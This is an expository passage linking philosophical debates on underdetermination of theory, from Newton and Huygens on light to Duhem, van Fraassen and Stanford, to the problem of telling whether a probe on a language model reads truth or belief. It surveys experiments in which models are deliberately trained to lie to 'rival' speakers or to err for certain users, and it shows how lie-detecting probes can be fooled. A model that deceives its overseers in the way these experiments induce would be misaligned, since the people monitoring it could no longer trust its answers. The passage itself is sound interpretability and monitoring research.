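The rivalry between two theories of light shows how such a tie arises and ends. Newton held that light consists of tiny particles, and Huygens that it consists of waves in a medium called the ether. Both theories could explain refraction, the bending of a ray as it enters water. If a ray meets the surface at an angle $i$ from the perpendicular and continues at an angle $r$, then $\sin i / \sin r$ is the same for every ray. This ratio, the index of refraction, is about 1.33 for light passing from air into water.

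On Newton's theory, the water attracts a particle straight down as it arrives. The pull adds to the particle's downward speed but leaves its speed along the surface unchanged, so $v_{\text{air}} \sin i = v_{\text{water}} \sin r$ and

$$\frac{\sin i}{\sin r} = \frac{v_{\text{water}}}{v_{\text{air}}}$$

On the wave theory, one end of a slanting wavefront enters the water first and slows down while the other end is still in air, so the front swings round. While one end covers a distance $v_{\text{air}}t$ in air, the other covers $v_{\text{water}}t$ in water. These distances are sides of two right-angled triangles that share the same stretch of surface as their longest side, which gives

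$$\frac{\sin i}{\sin r} = \frac{v_{\text{air}}}{v_{\text{water}}}$$

Both theories therefore imply a constant ratio, and once someone has measured it, both predict that a ray arriving at 45° continues at about 32°. They disagree about the speed of light in water. Light travels at about 300,000 km/s in air, and in water it should speed up to about 400,000 km/s if Newton was right or slow to about 225,000 km/s if Huygens was. As long as nobody could compare the speeds, measuring more angles could not help anyone choose between the theories.

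The first strong evidence favouring one theory over the other came from a different phenomenon. In 1819 the wave theory, as Augustin Fresnel had developed it, turned out to imply that the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, credits this experiment with ending the tie. A defender of the particle theory could still explain the spot by supposing that the edge of the disc exerts forces that steer particles there. But as the philosopher John Worrall observes, the defender would need to know about the spot before designing the forces. The wave theory implied the spot without such tailoring, which is a good reason to count the spot as stronger evidence for waves even though both theories can accommodate it.

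Arago also proposed comparing the speed of light in air and water, and Léon Foucault made the comparison in 1850 with a rotating mirror. The apparatus produced two spots of light, one colourless and one greenish from its passage through water. The greenish spot would fall to the left if light travelled faster in water, but it fell to the right, which meant that light travelled faster in air. Arago had expected such a result to prove that light is a wave.

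Duhem denied that this was a crucial experiment, meaning one that proves one of two theories by refuting the other. He had two reasons. First, Foucault's result counted against Newton's whole system of optics, which combined the hypothesis that light consists of particles with assumptions about the forces on them. Duhem was confident that physicists could have built a different particle optics that agreed with Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the trouble. Second, even a complete refutation of the particle hypothesis would prove the wave theory only if there were no third possibility. Maxwell supplied one when he showed that light could be a periodic electrical disturbance, without Huygens's mechanical waves.

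Duhem was right that the experiment did not refute the particle hypothesis by itself, but evidence can count heavily against a hypothesis without refuting it. Suppose a physicist in 1850 considered particles and waves equally likely, and was 90% sure that if light did consist of particles, Newton's account of refraction was correct. Suppose too that if Newton's account was wrong, particles were equally likely to be faster or slower in water. After Foucault's result, the probability of the particle hypothesis is

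$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.5} \approx 5\%$$

If the physicist was only 50% sure of Newton's account, the same result leaves the probability of the particle hypothesis at 20%. As Duhem said, how much the result counts against the hypothesis depends on how much the physicist trusted the other assumptions.

Duhem did not think that scientists were free to defend a theory forever. Jean-Baptiste Biot protected the particle theory for years with corrections and extra hypotheses, but gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem thought that "good sense", rather than logic, required this. Good sense is vague, and he admitted that it does not become clear to everyone at the same time. Later physics supported his warning about third possibilities over Arago's certainty. Dugas (1937), in *Physical method according to Duhem*, noted that after quantum theory no optical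 experiment could decide between particles and waves, and that the same was true of matter.

### The two-premise argument

Foucault had something to measure because the theories of light predicted different speeds. Incompatible theories are empirically equivalent if they have all the same observable consequences, which leaves an experimenter nothing to measure. Tulodziecki sets out a well-known argument that this is the normal condition of science. It has two premises:

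- **Equivalence premise:** every theory has incompatible rivals with the same observable consequences.
- **Equal-belief premise:** theories with the same observable consequences are equally believable.

If both are true, evidence is never a reason to believe a theory over all its rivals. The argument's target is scientific realism, the view that the success of our best theories is a good reason to think they are at least approximately true, including in what they imply about things nobody can observe. Anti-realists reply that success shows only that a theory is right about what we can observe.

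The argument looks stronger than it is when someone proves that rivals exist and then treats them as equally well supported. Someone who thinks that NASA faked the Moon landings can explain every photograph and rock sample by assuming a large enough conspiracy. Tulodziecki points out that the hoax theory may then be compatible with all the evidence, even though the evidence is still decisively against it.

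### Does every theory have an equivalent rival?

The best-known example comes from Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton believed that the universe as a whole was at absolute rest, but his laws predict the same observations if it drifts at a constant velocity $v$. Drift changes a body's position from $x$ to $x + vt$ but doesn't change the distances between bodies, so the gravitational forces stay the same. Adding a constant velocity also has no effect on acceleration. Each value of $v$ gives a different theory, and no observation could distinguish them.

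These theories are almost the same, though. The philosopher John Earman, who takes underdetermination seriously, found the example uninteresting because every version has the same picture of space, time and motion. Kyle Stanford, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on underdetermination, recommends that physicists avoid the problem by making no claim about the drift.

One example doesn't show that every theory has an empirically equivalent rival. André Kukla argued that only a recipe that works on any theory could show that. Given a theory $T$, one recipe produces the theory $T'$ that everything observable happens as $T$ predicts but $T$ itself is false. A second produces the theory that the world follows $T$ when somebody is watching and does something else otherwise. In a more elaborate version of the second, powerful beings run a copy of the universe on a machine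 that they occasionally switch off for repairs.

Such recipes always produce a rival, but Stanford (2001) objected in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* that they merely replace underdetermination with familiar philosophical puzzles, such as Descartes's demon who deceives us about everything. A person who takes that demon seriously has as much reason to doubt that tables exist as that electrons do. According to Tulodziecki, the trade-off is that a method guaranteed to produce rivals for every theory threatens all knowledge alike, while rivals that threaten a particular scientific theory are hard to find and not guaranteed to exist.

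In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) objects more specifically that someone who holds Kukla's $T'$ still needs all of $T$ to work out what to expect, but then denies that any of it is real. Norton compares this to a geology on which the world began in 4004 BC with all its fossils already in place. To know which fossils to expect, its supporters must first work out the long history they deny. The fossils are strong evidence for that history, and they give no reason to prefer 4004 BC to 8008 BC or last Tuesday.

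Norton also argued that giving examples of equivalent theories defeats its own purpose. To prove that two theories have the same observable consequences, a philosopher must describe those consequences, and usually the only practical way is to use each theory's own concepts. A proof short enough for a journal article is therefore likely to work by translating one set of concepts into the other. If the translation is complete, the two may well be one theory in different words. If part of one theory is left over, the other theory has the same observable consequences without it, so that part may correspond to nothing in the world.

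Norton's examples fit this description well. Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's special relativity predict the same results for every measurement with moving clocks and rods, but Lorentz added a state of absolute rest that no measurement could identify. Lorentz continued to believe in it long after 1905, while most physicists dropped it as superfluous. Norton admits that nothing forced them to drop it. He only needs to show that each known pair might really be a single theory, because a generalisation from doubtful examples is itself doubtful.

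There are some good replies to Norton's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* point out that physicists may not always be able to remove the extra structure, and that counting two formulations as one theory requires strong assumptions about how theoretical terms get their meaning. *Uniqueness* defends one such assumption, that a factual difference no evidence could reflect lies outside empirical science. Norton's argument also applies only to pairs of theories that someone can prove equivalent. It removes the examples meant to support the equivalence premise, but very different theories might still be equivalent without anyone being able to prove it.

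Earman offered what he considered better examples. Newtonian gravity has a rival that replaces the gravitational force with curved spacetime and predicts the same orbits. General relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that even an observer who lived for ever could not tell apart, because light from the distant parts would never arrive. He suggested that only a lack of imagination stops us from seeing such cases everywhere. Norton regards the two versions of gravity as one theory and discounts the universes as contrived. Most philosophers have resisted Earman's generalisation because the convincing cases all come from highly mathematical physics and give little reason to expect such cases in geology or medicine.

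### Consequences that change with instruments

Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked the equivalence premise from another direction in 1991. *Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin* (2020), a set of seminar slides on their paper, lists the three ordinary facts they relied on: what people can observe changes as instruments improve, theories need auxiliary assumptions to yield predictions, and scientists revise those assumptions over time. A theory's observable consequences can therefore change, so a finding that two theories share the same ones holds only for the time at which it is made.

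For example, Newton's theory of light always implied that light speeds up in water, but this became an observable consequence only when somebody could compare light's speed in water with its speed in air. A philosopher in 1700 who looked only at the angles of refraction might have declared Newton's theory and the wave theory equivalent, but by 1850 an experiment could distinguish them.

Defenders of the equivalence premise have answered in two ways. One is to apply the idea of equivalence to a theory together with all the assumptions used to test it, or even to what Quine called a system of the world, meaning everything a person believes. The other is to accept that particular ties break but insist that there is always some equivalent rival, even if it isn't the same one each time. A changing rival would still cause trouble whenever a scientist has to decide what to believe. Kukla's recipe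 guarantees that there is always a rival, because $T'$ shares $T$'s observable consequences by definition, whatever they turn out to be. But rivals of that kind are hard to take seriously. The claim that a serious rival is always available needs evidence of its own, and a handful of examples from physics isn't enough.

### Do equivalent rivals deserve equal belief?

Even if two theories share all their observable consequences, they need not be equally well supported. Norton traces the assumption that they must be to a crude account of evidence, on which an observation equally supports every theory that implies it. On this account, an observation that supports a theory $T$ supports "$T$, and the Moon is made of cheese" just as much.

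Better accounts of evidence require more than a fit between hypothesis and result. Deborah Mayo, for example, holds that a result supports a hypothesis only if the result would have been unlikely had the hypothesis been false. A randomised drug trial can meet this standard because, when chance alone decides who receives the drug, a large difference in recovery between the groups is unlikely unless the drug works.

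Laudan and Leplin argued more generally that a hypothesis can imply an observation without gaining support from it, and can also gain support from observations it doesn't imply. In one of their examples, the hypothesis is that reading scripture induces puberty in boys, and a study finds that boys who read scripture reach puberty. The hypothesis implies this result, but the result is no evidence for it, because everyone expected those boys to reach puberty anyway.

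Their example of support without implication is continental drift. The theory implies that regions of the earth once had different climates and that the magnetism of old rocks points in a different direction from that of recent ones. Geologists found the magnetic differences, which supported drift and, through it, the claim about climate, even though that claim implies nothing about magnetism.

Evidence from another field could break a tie between two incompatible theories $A$ and $B$ with identical observable consequences. Suppose a broader theory $G$ implies $A$, and this evidence raises the probability of $G$ from 20% to 80%. The probability of $A$ must then be at least 80%, so the probability of $B$ can be at most 20%.

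Tulodziecki reports that Samir Okasha objected in 1997 that Laudan and Leplin's reasoning depends on incompatible principles. They appear to assume that evidence for a claim supports any theory that implies the claim, and that evidence for a theory supports everything the theory implies. Together these principles let anything support anything. A black crow supports "all crows are black", so it supports "all crows are black and the Moon is made of cheese", and therefore it supports "the Moon is made of cheese". The objection shows that logical connections alone aren't enough to transfer support. It doesn't undermine the calculation with $A$ and $B$, which starts from evidence that raises the probability of $G$. Scientists have to establish case by case that the evidence does this.

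Leplin admits only those independently confirmed auxiliary hypotheses that fit theories already confirmed. *Empirical equivalence and underdetermination* raises the further objection that this restriction is inconsistent. The worry is reasonable, because if we choose $A$ for fitting our existing beliefs, the choice is only as secure as those beliefs.

A defender of equal belief can also compare whole systems instead of individual theories. $B$ lost to $A$ because it had no broader theory behind it, so the defender can imagine a complete rival system in which $B$ follows from a different broad theory that fits all the evidence as well as $G$ does. Nothing outside the two systems can then break the tie. Norton accepts that, on a Bayesian account, only the prior probabilities separate hypotheses with the same observational consequences, as with two probes that fit every label. Whether merits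 such as simplicity should influence those priors is a separate dispute. Laudan and Leplin therefore show how scientists can break ties between individual theories, but not that they can break every tie between complete systems. However, it is much harder to produce a rival to everything we believe than a rival to one theory.

### Accepting a theory without believing it

Van Fraassen responds that science aims for theories that are empirically adequate, not necessarily true. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true. On this view, called constructive empiricism, a scientist who accepts a theory believes that it is empirically adequate and can use it fully, without believing what it implies about unobservable things. A physicist in 1850 could have accepted the wave theory of light, trusted its predictions about spots and shadows, and taken no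 position on whether the ether existed.

An empirically equivalent rival does not undermine the case for accepting a theory, because if one is empirically adequate, so is the other. Acceptance is also less risky than belief. Adequacy is always at least as probable as truth, since a true theory must be empirically adequate but an adequate one may be false.

Believing only that a theory is empirically adequate is still risky, because an adequate theory has to be right about observations nobody has made yet. Two theories can fit every observation so far and still disagree about future ones. The wave theory of light later failed to predict how light knocks electrons out of metal. Critics ask why someone who doubts claims about unobservable things should trust a theory's untested predictions. Van Fraassen answers that a theory's adequacy is the least a scientist can believe and still make full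 use of the theory, and that taking this risk is no reason to take the bigger one of believing the theory is true.

Most philosophers of science are not persuaded that we should believe as little as possible rather than as much as the evidence supports. Philip Kitcher argued that the mere possibility of a rival theory is no reason for doubt, and asked sceptics to produce one so that scientists could judge how serious it was.

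### Rivals nobody has thought of

Stanford argues that scientists are not good at thinking of the serious rivals to their theories. If he is right, Kitcher's demand is unfair. Stanford accepts that there is no good general argument that theories have empirically equivalent rivals, but he thinks underdetermination doesn't depend on them. Theories that make different predictions about the future can fit today's evidence equally well, and a scientist deciding today what to believe has only today's evidence. Each such tie is temporary, but if there is nearly always another unconceived theory that fits as well, the scientist is almost never free of the problem.

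Stanford draws his evidence from the history of science. Scientists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's, and then to today's theories. At each stage, the evidence they had also supported the later theories, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford infers that today's evidence probably also supports theories nobody has conceived. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, traces the problem to a 1975 paper by Lawrence Sklar, but John Stuart Mill had a similar idea in the nineteenth century. He suspected that for any two hypotheses that fit the known facts, there were probably a thousand more that our minds are not equipped to imagine.

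Duhem's worry about third possibilities limits what anyone can learn by elimination. Suppose a physicist assigns a probability of 45% to the particle theory, 45% to the wave theory, and 10% to theories that nobody has thought of. An experiment then gives a result that is impossible under the particle theory, certain under the wave theory, and 50% likely under the unknown theories. The probability of the wave theory rises to 90%, and that of the unknown theories stays at 10%. If the result were also certain under the unknown theories, their probability would rise to 18%.

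In *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, Sample recounts how critics of Stanford's induction reply that particular circumstances explain why past scientists failed to conceive of later theories. If those circumstances no longer hold, past failures are weaker evidence that present scientists are missing alternatives too. Sample thinks it is more useful to ask what scientists ought to do about alternatives they may have missed. Stanford concedes that history gives only fallible evidence here. But unlike Kukla's recipes, the historical record contains rivals that scientists eventually took seriously enough to adopt.

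## Checking whether a set of labels can separate two readings of a probe

When the trusted labels fit both a truth reading and a human-belief reading of a probe, the researcher should first work out why. In some cases a little extra labelling would separate the two readings, and in others no human labeler could help. The held-out score looks the same in both cases, so the researcher has to check what each reading predicts for the labelled examples.

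### Three kinds of tie

The simplest tie involves only one probe. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared. When checking additions for Bob, for example, a model accepted a result only if its first digit was one higher than in the true sum. The researchers then trained a probe on Alice's prompts to predict which statements Alice would call true. This creates a description tie, because the probe could be reading either the correct answer or what the model is about to output. Bob's prompts can break the tie because the two descriptions predict different probe results there. In the middle layers, the probes usually still gave the correct answer on Bob's prompts.

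In a coverage tie, two probes agree on the labelled questions but disagree on others that somebody could have labelled. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negations of those statements. For Llama-2-7B, a small and fairly old model, the probes did no better than chance on any of the six topics. For the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, they beat chance on all six. Anyone who can label "Paris is in France" can also label "Paris is not in France". If only affirmative statements are labelled, a truth probe is tied with a probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together. Labelling a few negated statements would separate them.

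In a verification tie, the two probes disagree only on questions that no available labeler can answer. For example, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when $n$ points lie on a flat surface. For decades, mathematicians widely believed his conjecture that no arrangement could do much better than a square grid. OpenAI describes how one of its models disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs for infinitely many values of $n$. Will Sawin showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. If a truth probe had rejected the conjecture before the disproof and a human-belief probe had accepted it, a researcher could have seen that they disagreed, but nobody could have said which was right.

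A verification tie lasts only until the means of checking change. In September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". Quanta Magazine reports that the programming language Lean has verified the proof, which gave a trusted label to a question nobody could label in August. Such a label also changes what informed people believe, so a researcher who wants to use it to separate truth from belief needs probe readings from a model that finished training before the answer came out.

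### How the ties compare with the precedents

A coverage tie is ordinary underspecification. The hospital with a new type of camera faced one, and its doctors could have labelled photographs from that camera before relying on the system.

A coverage tie is also a case of transient underdetermination, and so is a verification tie, though a verification tie may last much longer. It resembles the rivalry between the particle and wave theories of light before Foucault's experiment. New means of checking can end it, as Laudan and Leplin would expect.

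In a description tie, "reads the correct answer" and "reads what the model will output" make opposite predictions wherever the model lies. They therefore can't be a single theory in different words, as the apparent rivals in Norton's pairs may be, because two wordings of one theory always make the same predictions.

Worrall (2011), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, calls theories data equivalent if they fit the same data in hand, and empirically equivalent only if they share every consequence that can be stated in purely observational terms. He argues that a data-equivalent rival is always available but need not be equally well supported. A truth probe and a human-belief probe that fit the labels equally well are data equivalent. Their equal fit does not show that they would agree on other questions, or that a researcher has equal reason to trust them.

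The main difference between choosing a probe and choosing between fully equivalent theories is that a researcher can find the cases where two probes disagree. They can put any question to the model, run both probes on the activations and compare the answers. They can do this without knowing the correct answer, which they need only to decide which probe is right. A physicist can't list such cases for van Fraassen's drifting universes, because no observation distinguishes them.

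Knowing where two probes disagree is useful even before anyone knows which one is right. If they agree on every question that a company intends to ask, the company can use either. If they disagree on 300 questions out of 10,000, the researcher knows which 300 are worth labeling. But a researcher who has found only the human-belief probe has nothing to compare it with, which is Stanford's worry about unconceived theories applied to probes.

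A probe is also harder to adjust after a failed test than a theory is. Tulodziecki notes that a determined defender can keep adjusting the losing theory's auxiliary assumptions until it fits the evidence again, which turns one temporary tie into an endless series of them. A trained probe has fixed weights, which already determine its answers to new questions. The description of the probe is easier to adjust, because after a surprising result a researcher could always say that the probe reads the beliefs of slightly better-informed people than first assumed. Researchers can guard against this by writing down exactly what each reading predicts before they look at the results.

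### A game in which the model should lie

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) deliberately built a description tie and then broke it. Each round begins by giving a language model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A speaker then claims to be the model's ally or rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes every round (such as L for 0 and K for 1), so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter the model is about to produce.

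Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, by rewarding it for playing this game well. A true answer to an ally earned 1 point and a false one lost 1. A false answer to a rival earned 1.5 points and a true one lost 2. After training, the model lied to rivals in every round Jayabahu evaluated.

Every round has both a true bit and a prescribed answer, which is what the rules tell the model to say:

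| | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, flag set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally, flag set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival, flag set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival, flag set to 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two columns are the same in the ally rounds. A truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe trained on those rounds would therefore have the same activations and labels, and end up with the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Rounds like these are a natural choice for training a truth probe because people expect honest answers in them.

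The test used new rival rounds and a measure called AUROC. A probe gives each round a score $s$, with higher scores meaning that the answer is more likely to be 1. Take one round at random whose label is 1, with score $s_1$, and one whose label is 0, with score $s_0$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_1 = s_0)$$

A value of 1 means the probe ranks every example labeled 1 above every example labeled 0, and a value of 0 means it ranks every such pair backwards. Guessing would give 0.5.

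In rival rounds, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. Changing the label from one to the other swaps the ones and the zeros, so every pair that the probe ranked correctly becomes a pair that it ranks backwards. Ties still count for half. Therefore

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.4 to two rival rounds in which the bit is 1, and 0.3 and 0.9 to two in which it is 0. Only one of the four pairs is in the right order for truth (0.4 is above 0.3), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The other three pairs are in the right order for the prescribed answer, so its AUROC is 0.75.

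At the model's final layer, the probe trained on ally rounds scored 0.006 for truth, averaged over three separately trained copies of the model. The same probe necessarily scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so reversing its answers would recover the bit almost perfectly. Someone who saw only the truth score might miss this and conclude that training the model to lie had destroyed or hidden its knowledge of the bit.

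Jayabahu then trained new probes on ally and rival rounds together, with the true bit as the label. The prescribed answer no longer fitted those labels, because it was wrong in every rival round. The new probes scored 1.000 on the same rival test rounds for all three copies of the model.

A researcher could also have reversed the first probe and scored 0.994 on rivals, but the reversed probe would have been wrong about allies. The mixed probe's weights point in a clearly different direction from the ally probe's. (Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probe's scores on new ally rounds, so there is no direct confirmation that one probe works for both audiences.)

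When two descriptions of a probe fit identical labels, those labels cannot show which description is right. Jayabahu trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the game with larger training steps and batches, and its ally-trained probe scored 0.056 for truth on rival rounds. Another copy, trained with different settings, learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and its ally-trained probe scored 0.815. In the ally rounds, the truth label and the prescribed-answer label were identical for both copies, so a researcher could not have predicted the difference by inspecting those labels.

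### What the game leaves open

The most serious limit is that the prompt states the secret bit. The successful probe may only be reading a copy of the bit, which is very different from reading what a model has concluded about a difficult question. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to lie to rivals, the mixed probe did no better than guessing through layer 16 but reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed. But no model lied reliably in this version, so it does not reproduce the main result.

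The mixed probes also had about twice as much training data, 700 rounds compared with roughly 350. Quantity alone probably doesn't explain the change from 0.006 to 1.000, because another 350 ally rounds would have fitted both descriptions as well as the first 350 did. But Jayabahu did not compare training sets of equal size, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

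Mixed training requires labelled examples of the model lying. Jayabahu had them because the experimenter chose the bit. Someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may have no such examples.

### Two probes that passed the same test

Jayabahu's game also produced a coverage tie. This time the model was Llama-3.1-8B with no special training, and it received one of 15 differently worded instructions on how to treat rivals. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally rounds under a standard wording and froze its weights, and also trained a new probe on the ally rounds for each of the other 14 wordings.

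Under one wording, the fixed probe and the fresh probe both labelled 100% of new ally rounds correctly. On the same set of rival rounds, the fixed probe scored 0.986 for truth and the fresh probe 0.080. A researcher who validated them only on allies would have had no reason to prefer either, and about an even chance of picking the one that is nearly always backwards about rivals.

Across all 14 wordings, the fresh probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while the fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Much of the variation came from retraining the probe, but the fresh scores alone would have suggested that certain instructions make the model hide the truth. A fixed probe is not always safer, though. When Jayabahu moved fixed probes to the version with the queues, the score fell as low as 0.282 on one model, while probes trained on that version reached 1.000.

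### Tabulating the readings before training

A researcher can detect perfect aliasing before training anything by making a table with a row for each labelled example and a column for every property that the probe might plausibly read. If two columns are identical, the labels cannot separate those readings.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, provide good candidates for the list. They tested whether existing probes had learned to detect likely text, the beliefs of a character the model was playing, or obedience to instructions. In the obedience test, for example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared as "(13)", which broke the formatting rule, and a wrong answer appeared as "[11]", which followed it. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests.

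One of those probes was trained on conversations in which a user asked the model to state a fact and the model replied with a true or false statement. It scored 0.105 on the obedience test. The problem would have been visible in a table, where "true" and "obedient" have identical columns because a true statement obeys the request and a false one does not. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on similar data but added questions on which the model was instructed to answer falsely, and that probe scored 1.000.

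Here is a small table of the same kind. The question in the first four rows is "What is the capital of France?", and in the last two it is "What is the capital of Australia?" A 1 means the model's answer has the property named at the top of the column.

| Instructions | User's guess | Model's answer | True | Informed people believe it | Obeys instructions | Matches user's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
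| Be truthful | Paris | Paris | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Be truthful | Paris | Rome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer falsely | Paris | Rome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer falsely | Paris | Paris | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Be truthful | Sydney | Canberra | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Be truthful | Sydney | Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four columns are identical in the first two rows, so a probe trained only on examples like these could be reading any of the four properties. The third and fourth rows separate truth from obedience, and the last two separate truth from agreement with the user. The six rows are therefore a separating design for truth and either of those alternatives, but not for truth and informed belief, because those two columns match in every row.

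The rows should use facts that the model has learned correctly. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, even a perfect truth probe will disagree with the label. To avoid this, Von Klinski and colleagues dropped every question that the model answered wrongly when it had no incentive to lie.

A few separating rows may not be enough. If two readings agree on a share $p$ of the examples, then getting at least $m$ examples on which they differ takes, on average,

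$$N = \frac{m}{1-p}$$

examples in total. Jayabahu uses 25 as a bare minimum for $m$. That requires 100 examples if the readings agree 75% of the time, 500 if they agree 95% of the time and 2,500 if they agree 99% of the time. If they always agree, no number is enough.

Training can still produce the wrong probe even when many rows separate the two readings. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked four models questions about mathematics and films, then asked each model whether it believed its own answer. The models rejected some correct answers and endorsed some wrong ones, so the columns for "correct" and "endorsed by the model" differed. Lu made a probe by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. In all eight tests where the probe was built from one subject and tested on the other, it tended to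 rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected.

Unequal numbers of the four combinations of correctness and endorsement can cause this. Suppose a model endorses 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and that correctness and endorsement each add separately to the activations. The difference between the average activations for correct and wrong answers then includes half (0.8 − 0.3) of the full effect of endorsement. If that effect is much larger than the effect of correctness, it dominates the probe. Lu also tried a probe that gave all four combinations equal weight, which should remove the problem if the effects simply add. In all eight tests on the other subject, this probe also ranked the conflicting answers the wrong way round more than half the time. So a separating design can show that a probe reads the wrong property without producing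 one that reads the right property.

A table also covers only the readings someone thought to include. On Gemma 4, a newer model, von Klinski and colleagues found that one earlier probe was nearly perfect on all three of their tests. But it scored only 0.171 at telling true answers from false ones when the model played a character who rejects established facts, such as a flat-earther. They concluded that there were probably other properties they had not identified.

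To separate truth from informed belief, the table needs a row like Erdős's conjecture, which has a 0 under "True". Its entry under "Informed people believe it" is 1 for mathematicians before the disproof and 0 for mathematicians who have read the disproof, so the researcher has to specify which people the column refers to and what information they have. If the column refers to people who know everything the labelers know, every correct new label will add the same value to both columns.

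## Finding rival probes and labelling the questions on which they disagree

A table of readings can show whether a set of labels separates truth from belief, but it doesn't supply probes to compare. Ordinary training returns one probe. To find questions that probe might get wrong, a researcher needs a rival probe that fits the labels about as well but answers some other questions differently.

### Refitting the probe and searching for other directions

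The easiest way to look for a rival probe is to train the probe again with something changed. For contrast-consistent search (CCS), changing the random seed can be enough to produce one. Schouten and Bloem trained 30 CCS probes on each of several datasets, varying only the seed. All 30 were about 100% accurate on comparisons of numbers, but on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%, so they can't all have found the same feature.

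In the subtler Alice experiment of Farquhar and colleagues, about half the probes followed Alice's opinion. If each training run uses a different random seed and is equally likely to find either feature, five runs will all find the same one about 6% of the time, and ten runs about 0.2%. But a feature that training finds only once in 100 runs has a 74% chance of being missed in 30 runs. Logistic regression gives the same probe whatever the seed, so to look for a rival the researcher has to change the sample of labelled questions, the wording of the prompts or the layer.

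Burns planned to search for further consistent features. Schouten and Bloem found a way to list the candidates in one step. They add each contrast pair's "Yes" and "No" activations, which cancels any feature that takes opposite values on the two texts and leaves what the texts share. Solving an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation in linear algebra, then gives a list of perpendicular directions, ranked by how much variation the cancelling removes. If the first direction scores far above the rest, the texts probably differ in only one feature, while several high scores suggest several candidates.

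Two directions stood out on COPA, a dataset of questions about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. The first tracked whether an answer described something pleasant, such as gracious guests, or unpleasant, such as hungry ones, and it picked the correct answer only 53% of the time. The second was right 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS probes. A researcher who had stopped after finding the first direction would have concluded that the model had learned almost nothing about causes.

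However, two perpendicular probes can still agree on nearly every question. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports a slower search that ran CCS 20 times and required each new probe to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly, which looks like evidence of 20 separate truth-like features. A commenter replied that many perpendicular directions can each carry nearly all the information about a single variable. Suppose 20 activations are nearly equal. A probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have perpendicular weights but give almost identical answers. To find rivals, researchers should therefore compare the probes' answers rather than the angles between their weights.

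Requiring the probes' answers to be uncorrelated, as Burns suggested, is too strict. If a truth feature and a human-belief feature disagree on one question in 200, and each answers "true" half the time, the correlation between them is 0.99. A search that had found one would reject the other as too similar.

### Training probes to disagree

In 2022, two groups made disagreement part of the training itself. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, imagined a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds both fit the labels perfectly. Their method, DivDis, trains several classifiers together on top of one shared network, much as a researcher might train several probes on one language model. It uses labelled photographs and also unlabelled ones, which might include a cow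 in a desert. For classifiers $f_1, \dots, f_N$, training minimises

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i K(f_i)$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the labelled examples, and $I$ is the mutual information between two classifiers' answers on the unlabelled ones, which measures how much you can learn about one answer from the other. $K$ is a regulariser that keeps each classifier's mix of answers close to a preset mix, so that none can differ from the others just by answering "cow" every time. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

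Suppose two classifiers each answer "cow" for half the photographs. Their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum, whether they always agree or always disagree, so copying one classifier and reversing every answer does not lower it. The minimum, 0 bits, occurs when their answers are unrelated, in which case they agree on about half the photographs.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, took a more direct approach called D-BAT. They trained one model normally, then trained a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data. If the models assign probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ to the same answer, the second pays a penalty of

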